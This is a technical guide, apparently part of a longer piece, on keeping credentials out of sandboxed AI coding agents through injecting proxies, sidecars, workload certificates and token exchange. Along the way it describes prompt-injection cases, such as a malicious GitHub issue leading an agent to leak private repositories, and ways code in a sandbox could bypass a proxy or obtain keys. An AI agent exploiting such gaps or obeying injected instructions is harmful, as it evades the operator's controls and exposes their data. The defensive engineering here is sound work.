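This approach is based on the passkey, which lets people log in to websites without a password. With a passkey, the browser determines which site a signature is for, so a fake site can't trick the user into signing in to the real one. In Ganesan's design, the software that launches the agent determines this, taking the address from the live connection rather than from the model.

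Before the agent can use a key, a person signs a mandate that lists the permitted services, the permitted actions and an expiry date. The authenticator checks each action against the mandate before signing. For actions marked as risky in the mandate, such as publishing a package, the authenticator also sends a summary to the person's phone and waits for approval. The service verifies all this and issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

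Ganesan has not built a full version of the design and reports no measurements, but estimates from incident reports that it would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two. One of the three is the 2025 attack on Nx, a software package, in which malicious versions harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The estimate for Nx is credible because there would have been no keys on disk to collect.

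The design is weaker against code that requests a signature instead of stealing the key. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program made a request, so the authenticator relies on a software check that an attacker with administrator access can defeat. The design also needs a launcher that the agent can't alter. In the running example, the harness is inside the sandbox, so the operator would have to move at least the harness's network connections outside it.

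Ganesan correctly objects that the secrets held by proxies are still bearer tokens, which matters if somebody breaks into the proxy. But a proxy works with GitHub as it is, whereas Ganesan's full design needs services to verify mandates and signatures. For services that support neither, Ganesan allows a broker that obtains ordinary tokens and never shows them to the model, much like an injecting proxy.

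### What a proxy costs

A proxy is one more system to maintain, and if it fails, the agent loses access to every service behind it. It also gathers credentials in one place, which makes it a better target for attackers. Cloudflare says the difficulties of building one are intercepting all the traffic, keeping the rules easy to change, and doing this efficiently. It says its product adds very little delay because the proxy runs on the same machine as the sandbox, but it gives no measurements. A small delay is unlikely to matter when an agent spends most of its time waiting for a model.

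A rough calculation, again with invented figures, shows when the effort pays. Suppose a proxy takes five days to set up and one day a month to maintain, or 17 days in the first year. Suppose also that it cuts the yearly chance of a stolen credential from 5% to 1%. It breaks even if a theft would cost at least

17 / (0.05 − 0.01) = 425 days of work.

A token for a company's private source code could plausibly do that much damage, unlike a token for a test server. If adding another service to an existing proxy takes one day, the threshold for that service is only 25 days.

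Injection is not worth the effort when the credential opens only public or dummy data, or when the agent runs for an afternoon with a narrow token that expires the same day. It also adds little protection against copying if the service enforces sender-constrained tokens and the private key is already out of the agent's reach. These exceptions are rarer on a platform with a built-in proxy, which removes most of the set-up work.

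### Choosing for each service

The table compares the places where the credential can be kept. Sender-constrained tokens have two rows, one for a key kept inside the sandbox and one for a key kept outside it. The host is the machine that runs the sandbox.

| Placement | Copying from the sandbox | Replay from elsewhere | Misuse during the session | Compromise of the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key inside | Possible | Works until somebody revokes the key | Possible | Exposes the key |
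| Short-lived token inside | Possible | Works until the token expires | Possible | Exposes each new token while the intruder remains |
| Sender-constrained token, key inside | Possible for both token and key | Works if the thief has both | Possible | Exposes both |
| Sender-constrained token, key outside | Possible for the token only | Fails, except with DPoP proofs signed in advance | Possible | Lets the intruder use the key, and copy it unless hardware holds it |
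| Injected credential | Nothing to copy | Fails | Possible | Exposes the credential if the proxy is on the same host |

Wherever the credential is kept, it can still be misused during the session. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, an attacker who did not need the token used a malicious GitHub issue to get an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. Rules on requests and narrower permissions defend against this kind of misuse.

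For the coding agent, the model API key should go in the proxy, because it is typically a long-lived bearer key and the agent uses it at every step. The exception is a brief experiment with a key that has a low spending limit and is revoked afterwards.

For GitHub, the operator should use a short-lived token that covers the one repository, and keep it in the proxy too. If the agent only reads public code, it may not need a token at all.

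The ticket service's private key should be kept in a sidecar, because a stolen copy would work for as long as the certificate is valid. If the service also requires certificate-bound tokens, the sidecar should request them itself, since those tokens work only with the certificate it holds.

Where to keep the object store's credential depends on what the cloud provider offers. If the provider issues temporary credentials that cover only the test data and the log folder, the operator can reasonably put them in the sandbox, provided the logs contain no secrets. If the store accepts only long-lived keys, a program outside the sandbox should hold the key and sign the requests. Some setups need no credential. For example, Cloudflare's proxy can read from Cloudflare's own object store through an internal connection, and can restrict each sandbox to files stored under that sandbox's identifier.

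## Adding API keys and tokens at an outbound proxy

Suppose the coding agent has pushed a fix for a rounding bug to a branch called `fix-1042`. Its POST request to open a pull request leaves the client with the placeholder `proxy-managed` where GitHub expects a token (the repository and bug are illustrative):

```
POST /repos/example-co/billing/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed
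Content-Type: application/json

{"title": "Fix rounding in invoice totals",
 "head": "fix-1042", "base": "main"}
```

The proxy only has to change the third line. This is difficult mostly because the client encrypts the request before sending it.

### From the sandbox to GitHub and back

TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, also lets a client check which server it has reached. The server presents a certificate with its name on it, and the client accepts the certificate only if a certificate authority it trusts has signed it. A proxy that only forwards the encrypted bytes can't read or change the headers. An injecting proxy therefore keeps two TLS connections, one with the sandbox and one with GitHub, and edits the decrypted traffic between them.

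A tool such as curl asks the proxy for a tunnel by sending `CONNECT api.github.com:443`. The proxy first identifies the sandbox. In *Credential proxy*, a tutorial from the machine learning tools company ZenML, the demonstration gives each run its own bearer token, which works for the proxy but not for the wiki behind it. The Hermes agent uses a proxy called iron-proxy. According to Nous Research's developer guide, *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, each proxy token stands for one provider's key, and rotating the tokens cuts off every running sandbox. So the token alone doesn't show which sandbox sent a request. An operator with several customers needs an identity that code in the sandbox can't copy or change, such as the container identifier that Cloudflare uses.

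The proxy then compares the destination with its rules. Docker sends the GitHub credential to six hosts, including `api.github.com` for pull requests and `github.com` for pushing code. GitHub's package registry, `npm.pkg.github.com`, isn't one of them, so an agent that installs private packages needs a separate secret for that host. Iron-proxy answers a request for an unlisted host with a 403 error. It also checks the IP address that a permitted hostname resolves to, and refuses private addresses and the cloud metadata address, where programs on a cloud machine can often fetch that machine's credentials.

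If the destination passes, the proxy accepts the tunnel and impersonates GitHub. It creates a certificate for `api.github.com`, signs it with the key of a local certificate authority that the sandbox trusts, and completes the TLS handshake. Running curl in verbose mode shows the substituted certificate, as in the output in Collabnix's *network demo*, a community tutorial on Docker's sandboxes. That output also shows the proxy answering `CONNECT` with `200 OK` for a site it then refuses. The proxy accepts the tunnel in order to inspect the request, so a successful `CONNECT` doesn't prove that the rules permit the host.

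Now that it can read the request, the proxy deletes the `Authorization` header from the sandbox and writes its own:

```
POST /repos/example-co/billing/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer ghs_exampleTokenHeldByTheProxy
Content-Type: application/json
```

The proxy leaves the request body unchanged. It deletes the old header, even one that should hold only a placeholder, because a malicious bug report can give the agent the attacker's own GitHub token. If the proxy let that token through, the agent could upload private code to the attacker's account through a host that the rules permit.

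Next, the proxy connects to the real GitHub and checks its certificate against the public certificate authorities. The client in the sandbox can't make this check because it sees only the proxy's certificate. If someone has turned off verification in the proxy to get rid of an error message, a server impersonating GitHub could collect the real token.

GitHub creates the pull request and replies with `201 Created`. The proxy encrypts the reply for the sandbox and sends it back, perhaps after checking that it doesn't repeat the token. Then it writes a log entry, for example (illustrative):

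```
{"sandbox": "billing-7", "method": "POST", "host": "api.github.com",
 "path": "/repos/example-co/billing/pulls",
 "injected": ["Authorization"], "credential": "github-billing",
 "status": 201}
```

The log entry names the header and the credential but not the token's value. The proxy in ZenML's demonstration likewise prints `injected headers for wiki.local: ['Authorization']`. If several agents share a token, as OpenAI's research agents did, the proxy's log may be the only record of which sandbox made the request.

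### Getting the traffic to the proxy

All of this assumes that the request reaches the proxy. There are three usual ways to send it there.

| Method | What it covers | Local certificate authority | Software that isn't set up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the service's base URL | One client's calls to one service | Not needed | Connects to the service directly |
| Set proxy environment variables | Programs that read the variables | Needed for HTTPS | Connects directly, unless the network blocks it |
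| Redirect at the network | All traffic on the chosen ports | Needed for HTTPS | Reaches the proxy, but may reject its certificate |

The simplest way to send an agent's requests through the proxy is to change the base URL. Operators can set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to the proxy's address, and Claude Code then sends its model requests there. The proxy receives them as plain HTTP, adds the key and makes the encrypted connection to the API itself, so the sandbox doesn't need to trust any new certificates. This suits the coding agent's model API, which has one client and one address.

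This approach suits GitHub less well because Git, GitHub's command-line tool and every script that calls the API each need their own settings. GitHub's API responses also contain full URLs to `api.github.com`, such as the address of the next page of results, and a client that follows one bypasses the proxy.

Proxy variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` cover more software with less configuration. Curl, git, pip and npm all read them. Node.js's built-in `fetch()` ignores them by default, but from version 24 an operator can change that by setting `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1`. However, the variables can't force a program to use the proxy, because any program can ignore them or unset them for itself and its child processes.

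Docker runs two proxies on the host. According to the Docker architecture notes, programs that use the proxy settings go through a forward proxy, which adds credentials. All other TCP traffic goes through a transparent proxy, which requires no settings in the client. Both enforce the rules on destinations, but Docker's *Troubleshooting* warns that the transparent proxy doesn't inject credentials. The coding agent could easily run into this problem if its test suite starts containers of its own, since they may not inherit the proxy settings. GitHub would then receive the text `proxy-managed` as a token and reject it. This failure is confusing but safe, and the word `transparent` in the output of `sbx policy log` shows the cause.

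A proxy can also inject credentials into traffic that is redirected to it. In *inspect sandbox traffic with mitmproxy*, a guide from the sandbox company Freestyle, firewall rules send TCP ports 80 and 443 to the proxy without any environment variables in the sandbox. The rules also reject UDP port 443, which HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, uses. Clients then fall back to HTTPS over TCP, which the proxy can intercept. Cloudflare's outbound Workers also intercept traffic without the sandboxed program's cooperation. The local development version does this with routing rules inside the sandbox's own network, according to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*.

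Redirection covers only the ports listed in the rules. Freestyle's rules forward traffic on all other ports normally, so requests to a service on port 8443 would bypass the proxy. The operator has to block the remaining ports separately.

The strictest arrangement gives the sandbox no network. Anthropic's guide describes a container started with `--network none`, whose only way out is a Unix socket, a local communication channel, connected to a proxy on the host. A small relay inside the container lets ordinary programs use the socket through the proxy variables. Software that ignores the variables can't connect to anything and has to be fixed, but this is better than letting it bypass the proxy. For the coding agent, it is best to set the variables so that common tools work, and to restrict the network so that software that ignores them can't connect.

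### What TLS interception requires and breaks

The operator also has to make every program in the sandbox trust the local certificate authority. Adding the authority's certificate to the operating system's list works for some programs, but many others keep their own list or use one specified by an environment variable. The following table combines variables from Vercel's *system specifications*, which describe the cloud company's sandboxes, and from the documentation of devsandbox, a sandboxing tool for developers.

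| Software | Variable |
|---|---|
| curl | `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` |
| Git | `GIT_SSL_CAINFO` |
| Python's requests library | `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` |
| OpenSSL and programs built on it | `SSL_CERT_FILE` |
| Node.js | `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` |
| Cargo (Rust's package manager) | `CARGO_HTTP_CAINFO` |
| Amazon's cloud tools | `AWS_CA_BUNDLE` |
| gRPC (a protocol for calls between programs) | `GRPC_DEFAULT_SSL_ROOTS_FILE_PATH` |

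The variables don't all work the same way. Hermes points curl and Python at a file containing only the proxy's certificate authority. This file replaces their usual list of trusted authorities, so they reject GitHub's genuine certificate if they connect to GitHub directly. Vercel points its variables at the full system list with the proxy's authority added, so programs still accept genuine certificates.

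Node's variable always adds to the existing list of trusted certificate authorities. In Hermes, Node code that opens its own connection can therefore bypass the proxy and still verify GitHub's certificate. Nous Research partly addresses this with another Node setting, but advises against running untrusted Node code that opens raw connections if the operator depends on the isolation. This seriously restricts a coding agent in a JavaScript repository, where each `npm install` can run unreviewed package scripts. The operator has to block direct connections at the network, because the code can supply its own certificate list regardless of the certificate settings.

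Some software needs extra setup to work behind an intercepting proxy, and some can't work behind one at all. Java, for instance, normally keeps its trusted authorities in its own file, so the operator has to import the proxy's certificate when building the sandbox image. Certificate pinning is harder to handle because the program accepts only a certificate or key that its developers chose in advance, and rejects the proxy's substitute even if the system trusts it. sandbox0's *Network Policy* lists pinning among the cases that its injecting proxy doesn't support, along with programs that must read a real key from disk or a variable. The operator can exempt a pinned host from interception, but then the proxy can't read or change the request, and the credential has to come from somewhere else. Interception also breaks mutual TLS because the client's certificate reaches only the proxy, not the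 server.

A company network may already have its own intercepting proxy, which adds a second substitute certificate. Docker notes that agents can then fail with an error about a self-signed certificate in the chain, and recommends installing the company's certificate authority inside the sandbox as well. The risk is that users, and especially agents, will turn off certificate verification instead to clear the error.

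The local authority's key must also be kept secret, because it can sign a certificate that the sandbox will trust for any website. A thief who has the key and can redirect the sandbox's traffic can impersonate every service the agent uses. Cloudflare limits the damage by creating a separate authority for each sandbox. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), the key is temporary and never leaves a helper process outside the sandbox. Hermes creates one authority for the host and protects its key with file permissions. The authority is valid for ten years, and operators have to replace it by hand. That may be acceptable on one developer's laptop, but a company running agents for many customers should require separate, short-lived authorities.

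Whoever runs the proxy can also read everything that passes through it, including source code, cookies and any passwords the agent sends. A proxy that inspects traffic only to inject credentials for four hosts can leave connections to other permitted hosts encrypted.

### Replacing a placeholder or the whole header

Docker's proxy puts the credential into the header in one of two ways. For services it has built-in support for, such as GitHub, it overwrites the header regardless of what the sandbox sent. For what Docker calls custom secrets, it replaces a particular placeholder with the real value in headers the operator has chosen. It doesn't search request bodies. Hermes also uses substitution, and for Google's Gemini models it can replace the token in the request URL, where some clients put the key.

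Overwriting the credential header is the safer default. The proxy replaces whatever the agent puts in it, so an attacker's token can't get through in that header, and the proxy doesn't have to recognise a placeholder. The drawback is that the proxy adds the credential to every request to the host, including those that would have worked without one.

Substitution gives the operator finer control. Suppose the coding agent needs one token to read a shared library and another to open pull requests in its own repository. Both kinds of request go to `api.github.com`, so a rule that overwrites headers by host alone would use the same token for both. With two placeholders, the client can choose which token each request uses. But if a request contains another token instead of a placeholder, a proxy that only substitutes will forward it unchanged. The operator should test for this and, if necessary,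 add a rule that rejects unrecognised credentials.

Substitution can also fail when the placeholder is encoded. When git pushes over HTTPS, it normally uses Basic authentication, which joins the username and password and encodes them in base64. A proxy searching for `proxy-managed` won't find it without decoding the header first. Overwriting the header avoids this problem, provided that the proxy uses the form `github.com` expects from git, which differs from the form the API expects.

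The placeholder `proxy-managed` works for client libraries that only need the variable to be set. But some libraries also check the key's format, such as its prefix or minimum length, before they make any request. The program then stops with an invalid-key error before the proxy can supply a valid key. Docker recommends custom secrets for this case because they let the operator choose the placeholder. For a client that expects GitHub's older token format, `ghp_` followed by 36 zeros would probably pass the check, and anyone reading a log would see that it isn't a real token.

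A placeholder can still be useful to someone who steals it. A Hermes proxy token, for instance, gives access to the proxy. Nous Research limits this risk by making the proxy reachable only from the host and its containers, so a stolen token can't be used from another machine on the network.

### Four products and their defaults

Envoy, an open-source proxy common in service meshes, can inject credentials too, and Anthropic's guide suggests it for cloud deployments. Envoy's *Credential injector* describes a filter that authenticates requests from the program behind a sidecar by adding either a fixed credential or an OAuth token it fetches. Because the filter works on HTTP requests, the agent has to send Envoy plain HTTP or accept a certificate that Envoy holds, so the filter is easiest to use when the agent's base URL is changed to point to Envoy.

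The table compares Envoy with the other three products.

| Product | How traffic arrives | What happens to the agent's header | If something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | Forward proxy on the host | Overwritten for known services | An unattended sandbox starts without an unapproved credential |
| Cloudflare outbound Workers | Interception by the platform | Depends on the operator's code | Depends on the operator's code |
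| Hermes with iron-proxy | Proxy variables in a Docker container | Token replaced in known locations | The sandbox won't start if the proxy is down |
| Envoy's injector | Usually a sidecar | Kept by default | The request fails with a 401 error |

Envoy's default for existing headers is wrong for an agent. According to Envoy Gateway's *Credential Injection*, a guide to a related product that manages Envoy, the proxy leaves an existing `Authorization` header alone unless the operator sets `overwrite` to true. With that default, GitHub would receive `proxy-managed` in the running example, which the operator would soon notice, but the proxy would also let an attacker's token through unnoticed. Envoy counts the requests that already had a credential, so when `overwrite` is off, a sudden rise in that count is worth investigating.

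The sample configuration for Envoy's filter turns on `overwrite`, but it also sets `allow_request_without_credential` to true, which lets a request continue when the proxy has no credential to add. Envoy's reference text gives a stricter default, in which the proxy returns a 401 error. The default is better for an agent because the request fails at the proxy, where the operator can see it.

Envoy's *Generic Credential (proto)*, the reference for the component that adds fixed credentials, describes the component's security posture as unknown and restricts its use to deployments where both sides of the proxy are trusted. A sandbox running unreviewed code doesn't meet that condition. This warning comes from a mirrored copy of the reference and may be out of date, so anyone following Anthropic's suggestion should check the reference for the version they install.

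The operator writes Cloudflare's proxy as a short program, which makes it the most flexible of the four and the easiest to get subtly wrong. Cloudflare's published example matches `github.com` and sets a header called `x-auth-token`, but for the pull request, the operator would have to match `api.github.com` and set `Authorization`. The program can also change the rules while a sandbox is running, for example to allow package downloads during set-up and then block them. According to Cloudflare's *outbound traffic*, HTTPS requests from its plain containers, unlike those from its Sandboxes, skip the program's handlers until the operator turns interception on.

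Hermes has the narrowest coverage. Its documented tokens are for model providers, so it would handle the coding agent's model API but need further work to handle GitHub. If the proxy isn't running, Hermes won't start a Docker sandbox by default. If an operator has set `enforce_on_docker: false`, Hermes instead logs a warning and puts the real keys in the sandbox. An operator who changes the setting during an outage may forget to change it back.

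Docker's recommended set-up for GitHub is convenient but gives the agent broad access. It runs `gh auth token` on the host, which prints the logged-in developer's token. That token usually works on every repository the developer can change, and the proxy will add it to requests for any of them. A better command would print a short-lived token limited to the repository the agent is working on. The operator must keep that command's script where the agent can't edit it, because Docker runs it on the host, outside the sandbox.

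Short-lived tokens also need a suitable cache setting. By default, Docker keeps the result of such a command for 55 minutes. With the illustrative 15-minute GitHub token, the proxy could go on sending an expired token for

55 − 15 = 40 minutes.

Setting `--refresh 10m` would avoid this, as long as the command returns a new token each time. Cloudflare's handlers start using a changed secret on the next request, while Hermes has to restart its proxy to load one.

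### A credential sidecar in healthcare

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an attempt to give nine agents at a healthcare technology company this kind of protection. Maiti is an executive at the healthcare company Commure. The agents could run shell commands, and Maiti was concerned that a hijacked one might expose patient records.

In the design, each agent runs in a container on Kubernetes with a sidecar that holds its keys. The agent sends its model requests to `localhost:8443/v1/messages`, and the sidecar adds the API key and forwards them to Anthropic. This is the base URL method, so it doesn't need TLS interception. The sidecar also limits the rate, size and destination of requests. The design's three other layers are stronger isolation from the host, a list of permitted network destinations, and labels that mark which parts of its input the model should distrust.

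In an audit on 11 March 2026, an additional AI agent with access to all nine machines searched them for exposed secrets and found four serious problems on three machines. One machine had 12 credentials in a shell start-up file, including a GitHub token. On two machines, every user could read the configuration files, which held all of an agent's stored credentials. The fourth problem was an exposed key for Amazon's model service. The company fixed all four that day by removing the credentials from the start-up files and restricting access to the configuration files. Less serious problems on two machines, including a file with tokens in an agent's workspace, remained unfixed.

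These results don't measure how well the sidecar works, because the audited machines didn't have it. Maiti presents the design as deployed in the abstract but later calls it the "current migration target". The newest machine image, dated two days before the audit, still kept credentials in files that only their owner could read. An agent running under the owner's account can open those files. Maiti credits the sidecar with eliminating this class of exposure, which is a reasonable prediction if the agent's container has no secrets in it, but nobody tested it.

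Other claims also go beyond the paper's data. The paper reports 90 days of progressive hardening, but its dates run from 3 February to 11 March, which is 36 days. It matches its defences to eleven cases from an earlier study of attacks on agents, but it doesn't repeat the attacks, and it doesn't list the sidecar as the defence in any of the eleven. It gives no measurements for the sidecar. The only delays it gives are for the isolation layer, 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 for a reply from the model.

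The worked example also differs from the fleet, which reached Claude through Amazon's service rather than Anthropic's own API. Requests to Amazon often need a signature, and if the fleet's requests did, the sidecar would have had to do more than add a header.

The audit is more useful as evidence of how credentials spread. The fleet was at most a few months old and belonged to a company with security staff, yet a third of its machines had a serious exposure. Adding a proxy would not have removed the credentials already copied onto those machines. The clean-up saved backups of the shell files it edited, so the keys stayed on the machine unless somebody removed them from the backups too. Maiti does not report that anyone revoked the exposed keys. When the coding agent's GitHub token moves to the proxy, the operator should issue a new token for the proxy and revoke the old one, because nobody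 can be sure of finding every copy.

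## Supplying certificates and exchanged tokens from a sidecar

After moving the GitHub token to a proxy, the operator still has to store, replace and eventually remove it. The coding agent's ticket service requires a certificate instead of a token, and a platform can issue one to a running sidecar without anyone storing a secret in advance. The sidecar then makes the authenticated connection for the agent. With token exchange, it can also pass the ticket service the identity of the developer the agent is working for.

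### An identity with no stored secret

If a program needs a password to fetch its other secrets, somebody has to store that password too. Workload identity avoids this by relying on facts the platform can check directly, such as which machine a program runs on and which account started it.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identifying workloads. It gives each workload an identifier made of a trust domain and a path, for example `spiffe://example.com/agent/billing-7`. The workload proves its identifier with a signed token or with a short-lived certificate that contains it, which is more useful here.

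SPIRE, the standard's reference implementation, consists of a central server and a helper program on each machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with language models.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a certificate reaches a workload:

1. The operator registers the workload with the server, listing its SPIFFE ID and the properties that a program must have to receive it.
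2. The helper starts and proves which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, it presents an identity document that Amazon supplies to the virtual machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon.
3. The server issues the helper a certificate of its own and sends it the entries for the workloads it may serve.
4. The helper requests certificates for those workloads, and the server signs them.
5. A workload connects to a local socket and asks for its identity. The helper learns the caller's process ID from the operating system and looks up properties such as its user ID, file path or Kubernetes service account.
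6. If these match a registered entry, the helper returns the certificate.

The workload doesn't present a password in step 5. SPIFFE forbids the socket from requiring one, because a workload that has just started isn't expected to have any secrets.

The system still contains secrets. Anyone with the server's signing key can create any identity in the trust domain, and the reply in step 6 includes the certificate's private key, which SPIFFE requires to be unencrypted. The sidecar should be the only program near the agent that can request the private key, so the socket should be available only in the sidecar's container. Containers in the same Kubernetes pod (a group of containers that run together) share a service account. If the operator registers the workload by service account alone and also makes the socket available in the sandbox, the agent's code can request the key and copy it.

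The sidecar keeps its connection to the socket open, and the helper sends a new certificate and key over it when the old ones rotate. Nobody has to renew them by hand, so they can be short-lived.

### The connection to the ticket service

The ticket service has to trust the authority that issues these certificates. By default, the SPIRE server acts as its own certificate authority, which the operator would add to the ticket service's list of trusted authorities. A plugin can connect SPIRE to a company's existing authority instead. The service also needs rules for which SPIFFE IDs may read tickets and which may change them.

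To read bug report 1042, the agent's code sends ordinary HTTP to the sidecar (the port is illustrative):

```
GET /tickets/1042 HTTP/1.1
Host: localhost:9400
```

The sidecar opens a TLS connection to the ticket service and checks the service's certificate. The service requests a certificate in return, and the sidecar sends its own and signs part of the handshake with the private key. The service reads `spiffe://example.com/agent/billing-7` from the certificate and checks that this identity may read tickets. The sidecar then sends the agent's request over the encrypted connection, receives the reply over the same connection, and passes it to the agent as plain HTTP.

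This also uses the base URL method, so the sandbox doesn't need to trust a new certificate authority. If the agent and the sidecar share a pod, the unencrypted traffic stays on the pod's loopback interface, an internal connection that other machines can't reach. But port 9400 doesn't require a password, so any program in the sandbox can use it.

An agent can keep its access after a short-lived certificate expires. A service normally checks the certificate only when a connection opens, so a connection that the sidecar opened a minute before expiry can continue for hours. An operator who plans to cut an agent off by refusing to renew its certificate should also limit how long connections last.

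### Token exchange, field by field

The ticket service may also need to know who the agent is working for. Suppose a developer, Priya, has asked the agent to fix bug 1042, and the bug report contains customer data that only her team may read. Priya's login token doesn't identify the agent, and it may work on other systems too.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define a way to trade her token for a better one. The sidecar sends the authorization server a request with these main fields (the values are illustrative):

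| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` | Priya's token | The person the request is made for |
| `actor_token` | The agent's signed identity token | Who will use the new token |
| `audience` | `ticket-service` | Where the new token should work |
| `scope` | `tickets:read tickets:status` | What the new token should permit |

Each of the two tokens has a companion field that gives its type. Of the four fields in the table, the standard requires only the subject token. If the server agrees, it can issue a token with these contents:

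```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "aud": "ticket-service",
  "sub": "priya@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agent/billing-7" },
  "scope": "tickets:read tickets:status",
  "exp": 1791370800
}
```

The `sub` field (subject) names Priya, and `act` (actor) names the agent. The ticket service can now check that Priya may read the report, that the agent may act for her, and that the request is within the scope. It can also log both names.

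The standard calls this delegation. If the sidecar leaves out the actor token, the result is impersonation, in which the new token names only Priya and the ticket service can't distinguish the agent's changes from hers. Including the actor token doesn't guarantee delegation, because the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties. The operator should decode an issued token and check that it contains `act`.

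The server should also verify that this agent may act for Priya. Her token can contain a `may_act` field naming the permitted actor, and the server compares that field with the actor token. The server should require the sidecar to authenticate too. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

If the sidecar authenticated with a password, that password would be another secret to store. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, can accept a signed SPIFFE token instead. This feature follows an internet draft, not a finished standard. Keycloak doesn't require each token to have a unique identifier, because SPIFFE software reuses tokens. It therefore can't rely on identifiers to detect replays, and a thief who copies a token may be able to use it until it expires.

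Scopes and audiences multiply. If the sidecar asks for permission to read and update at both the ticket service and the company wiki, the token covers

2 scopes × 2 services = 4 permissions,

including permission to update the wiki, which the agent may not need. Separate tokens for the two services avoid this.

Priya's login token and the exchanged token also expire independently. Revoking the login token doesn't revoke the exchanged one unless the server has a mechanism for that, so the exchanged token should be short-lived. One example in the standard lasts 60 seconds. But if Priya's login token expires after an hour and work on the bug takes three, the sidecar has no valid token to exchange. It then needs a refresh token, which the server can issue for work that continues without the user, or the agent has to continue under its own identity with fewer permissions.

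### Red Hat's Kagenti demonstration

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (June 2026) combines certificates with token exchange. It uses Kagenti, an open-source project for running agents on Kubernetes. In the demonstration, a user, Alice, asks an agent named `summarizer-tech` to summarise a document. She logs in through Keycloak, and her request goes to a gateway called agent-service. AuthBridge, a sidecar built on Envoy, intercepts the request before it arrives and exchanges Alice's token for one that names both her and the agent. The gateway then sends the new token to the document service over mutual TLS, with a certificate that lasts one hour.

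The document service uses the certificate to identify the calling service and the token to identify the user that service is acting for. Red Hat doesn't issue certificates to users because SPIRE registers workloads at deployment, while users come and go with each login. The gateway's code contains no authentication logic, so developers can put other services behind the same sidecar without changing those services.

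The example token puts the agent in `sub` and Alice in `act`, which reverses the roles assigned by the standard Red Hat cites. A service that follows the standard would treat Alice as acting for the agent, and could check the wrong party's permissions. This causes no problem in a demonstration where the same people wrote both ends, but it could in a company that adds a ticket service from another vendor. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications lead to inconsistent descriptions of actors, and proposes a common format. That document is an individual internet draft, not a standard, and is due to expire in November.

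Red Hat's claim that a stolen token can't get past mutual TLS is true if the thief has no certificate. But the document service checks the certificate and the token independently, so another workload with an acceptable certificate might be able to use a stolen token. Binding the token to the gateway's certificate would prevent this.

The exchange also happens on the way in, so the gateway's code receives the new token and forwards it. That is reasonable for a fixed program, but for a coding agent it would be better to exchange the token on the way out, after the request has left the sandbox.

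A sidecar keeps a credential away from the agent only if the two don't share the file that holds it. In an earlier design, according to Kagenti's documentation, a helper wrote a Keycloak client secret to a shared volume, where the application read it. Kagenti's *AuthBridge* now says that a separate operator program registers the clients, with no registration helper in the pod. But other Kagenti documentation shows administrators how to print a workload's signed identity token by running `cat /opt/jwt_svid.token` in the agent's deployment, and code running there could presumably do the same.

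The demonstration also doesn't cover services such as GitHub, Slack and Amazon's object store, a gap Red Hat calls the "last mile" problem. Each service has its own form of authentication and won't accept Keycloak's token. Token exchange therefore helps the coding agent with the internal ticket service, but requests to GitHub still need an injected token. Red Hat presents all of this as work in development, not a supported product.

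### Attaching a token or handing it over

Microsoft offers a sidecar for Entra, its identity service. According to Microsoft, when an agent calls `/DownstreamApi`, the sidecar obtains a token, calls the service and returns the reply. The agent can instead call `/AuthorizationHeader` to get the token and use it itself.

| | Sidecar attaches the token | Sidecar hands over the token |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's endpoint | `/DownstreamApi` | `/AuthorizationHeader` |
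| What the agent's code receives | The service's reply | A bearer token |
| Use from another machine | Nothing to copy | Works until the token expires |
| Where rules on requests can apply | At the sidecar and the service | At the service |
| Changes to client software | Must send requests to the sidecar | Must fetch a header, then calls the service directly |

In both cases, the sidecar keeps the long-lived credential. Microsoft says that with its package for agent developers, the agent process never handles secrets, certificates or keys, but it also shows the sidecar returning an access token in a header that begins with `Bearer`. The claim is true only if short-lived access tokens don't count as secrets. For example, if a token lasts 60 minutes and the agent's sandbox shuts down after 10, a thief who copied the token could use it for another 50 minutes.

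It can be reasonable for a sidecar to hand over a token when developers have written all the code that runs beside it. In Microsoft's *Run the sidecar for local development*, the model chooses a weather tool, and the tool's fixed code fetches the header containing the token, makes the call, and returns the weather report to the model. The coding agent's sandbox also runs unreviewed code, so the agent should use the sidecar endpoint that attaches the token to the request.

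Even with that endpoint, the agent can still access some tokens. In Microsoft's design, when the agent works for a signed-in user, the agent's code passes the user's token to the sidecar, which exchanges it. Someone who stole the user's token would normally also need access to the sidecar, or its credential, to make the same exchange. It would still be safer for the system that starts the coding agent to send Priya's token directly to the sidecar.

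Operators control who can call the sidecar mostly through network restrictions. Microsoft's *Security Best Practices* tells them never to expose it publicly and to make it reachable only from within the same trust boundary, such as one pod or virtual network. This stops outsiders but not a malicious package in the sandbox, which is already inside the boundary.

The caller can also influence which token it gets. In the local example, the tool specifies an agent identity in the web address. The sidecar holds the credential of what Microsoft calls a blueprint, a template from which an organisation can create several agent identities. An operator should therefore test whether code in one agent's sandbox can name a different agent and get its token. Microsoft's reference material also shows callers overriding the scope for a single request, or asking for a token that represents the application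 instead of the user. If the coding agent's own permissions were broader than Priya's, hijacked code could ask for an application token to get around her limits. Entra should only issue permissions that somebody has granted, so the operator can reduce this risk by granting the agent's own identity very few permissions.

SPIFFE's local socket also hands credentials to the caller, and it goes further than Microsoft's design because it returns the private key. A sidecar that connects to the service itself gets its key this way. If the agent connects to the socket directly, the only advantage over a key file is that the key is short-lived.

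### Whom the certificate identifies

In the example, only the sidecar has the certificate's private key, so the ticket service can reliably verify that this sidecar opened the connection. It can't identify which program in the sandbox sent the request.

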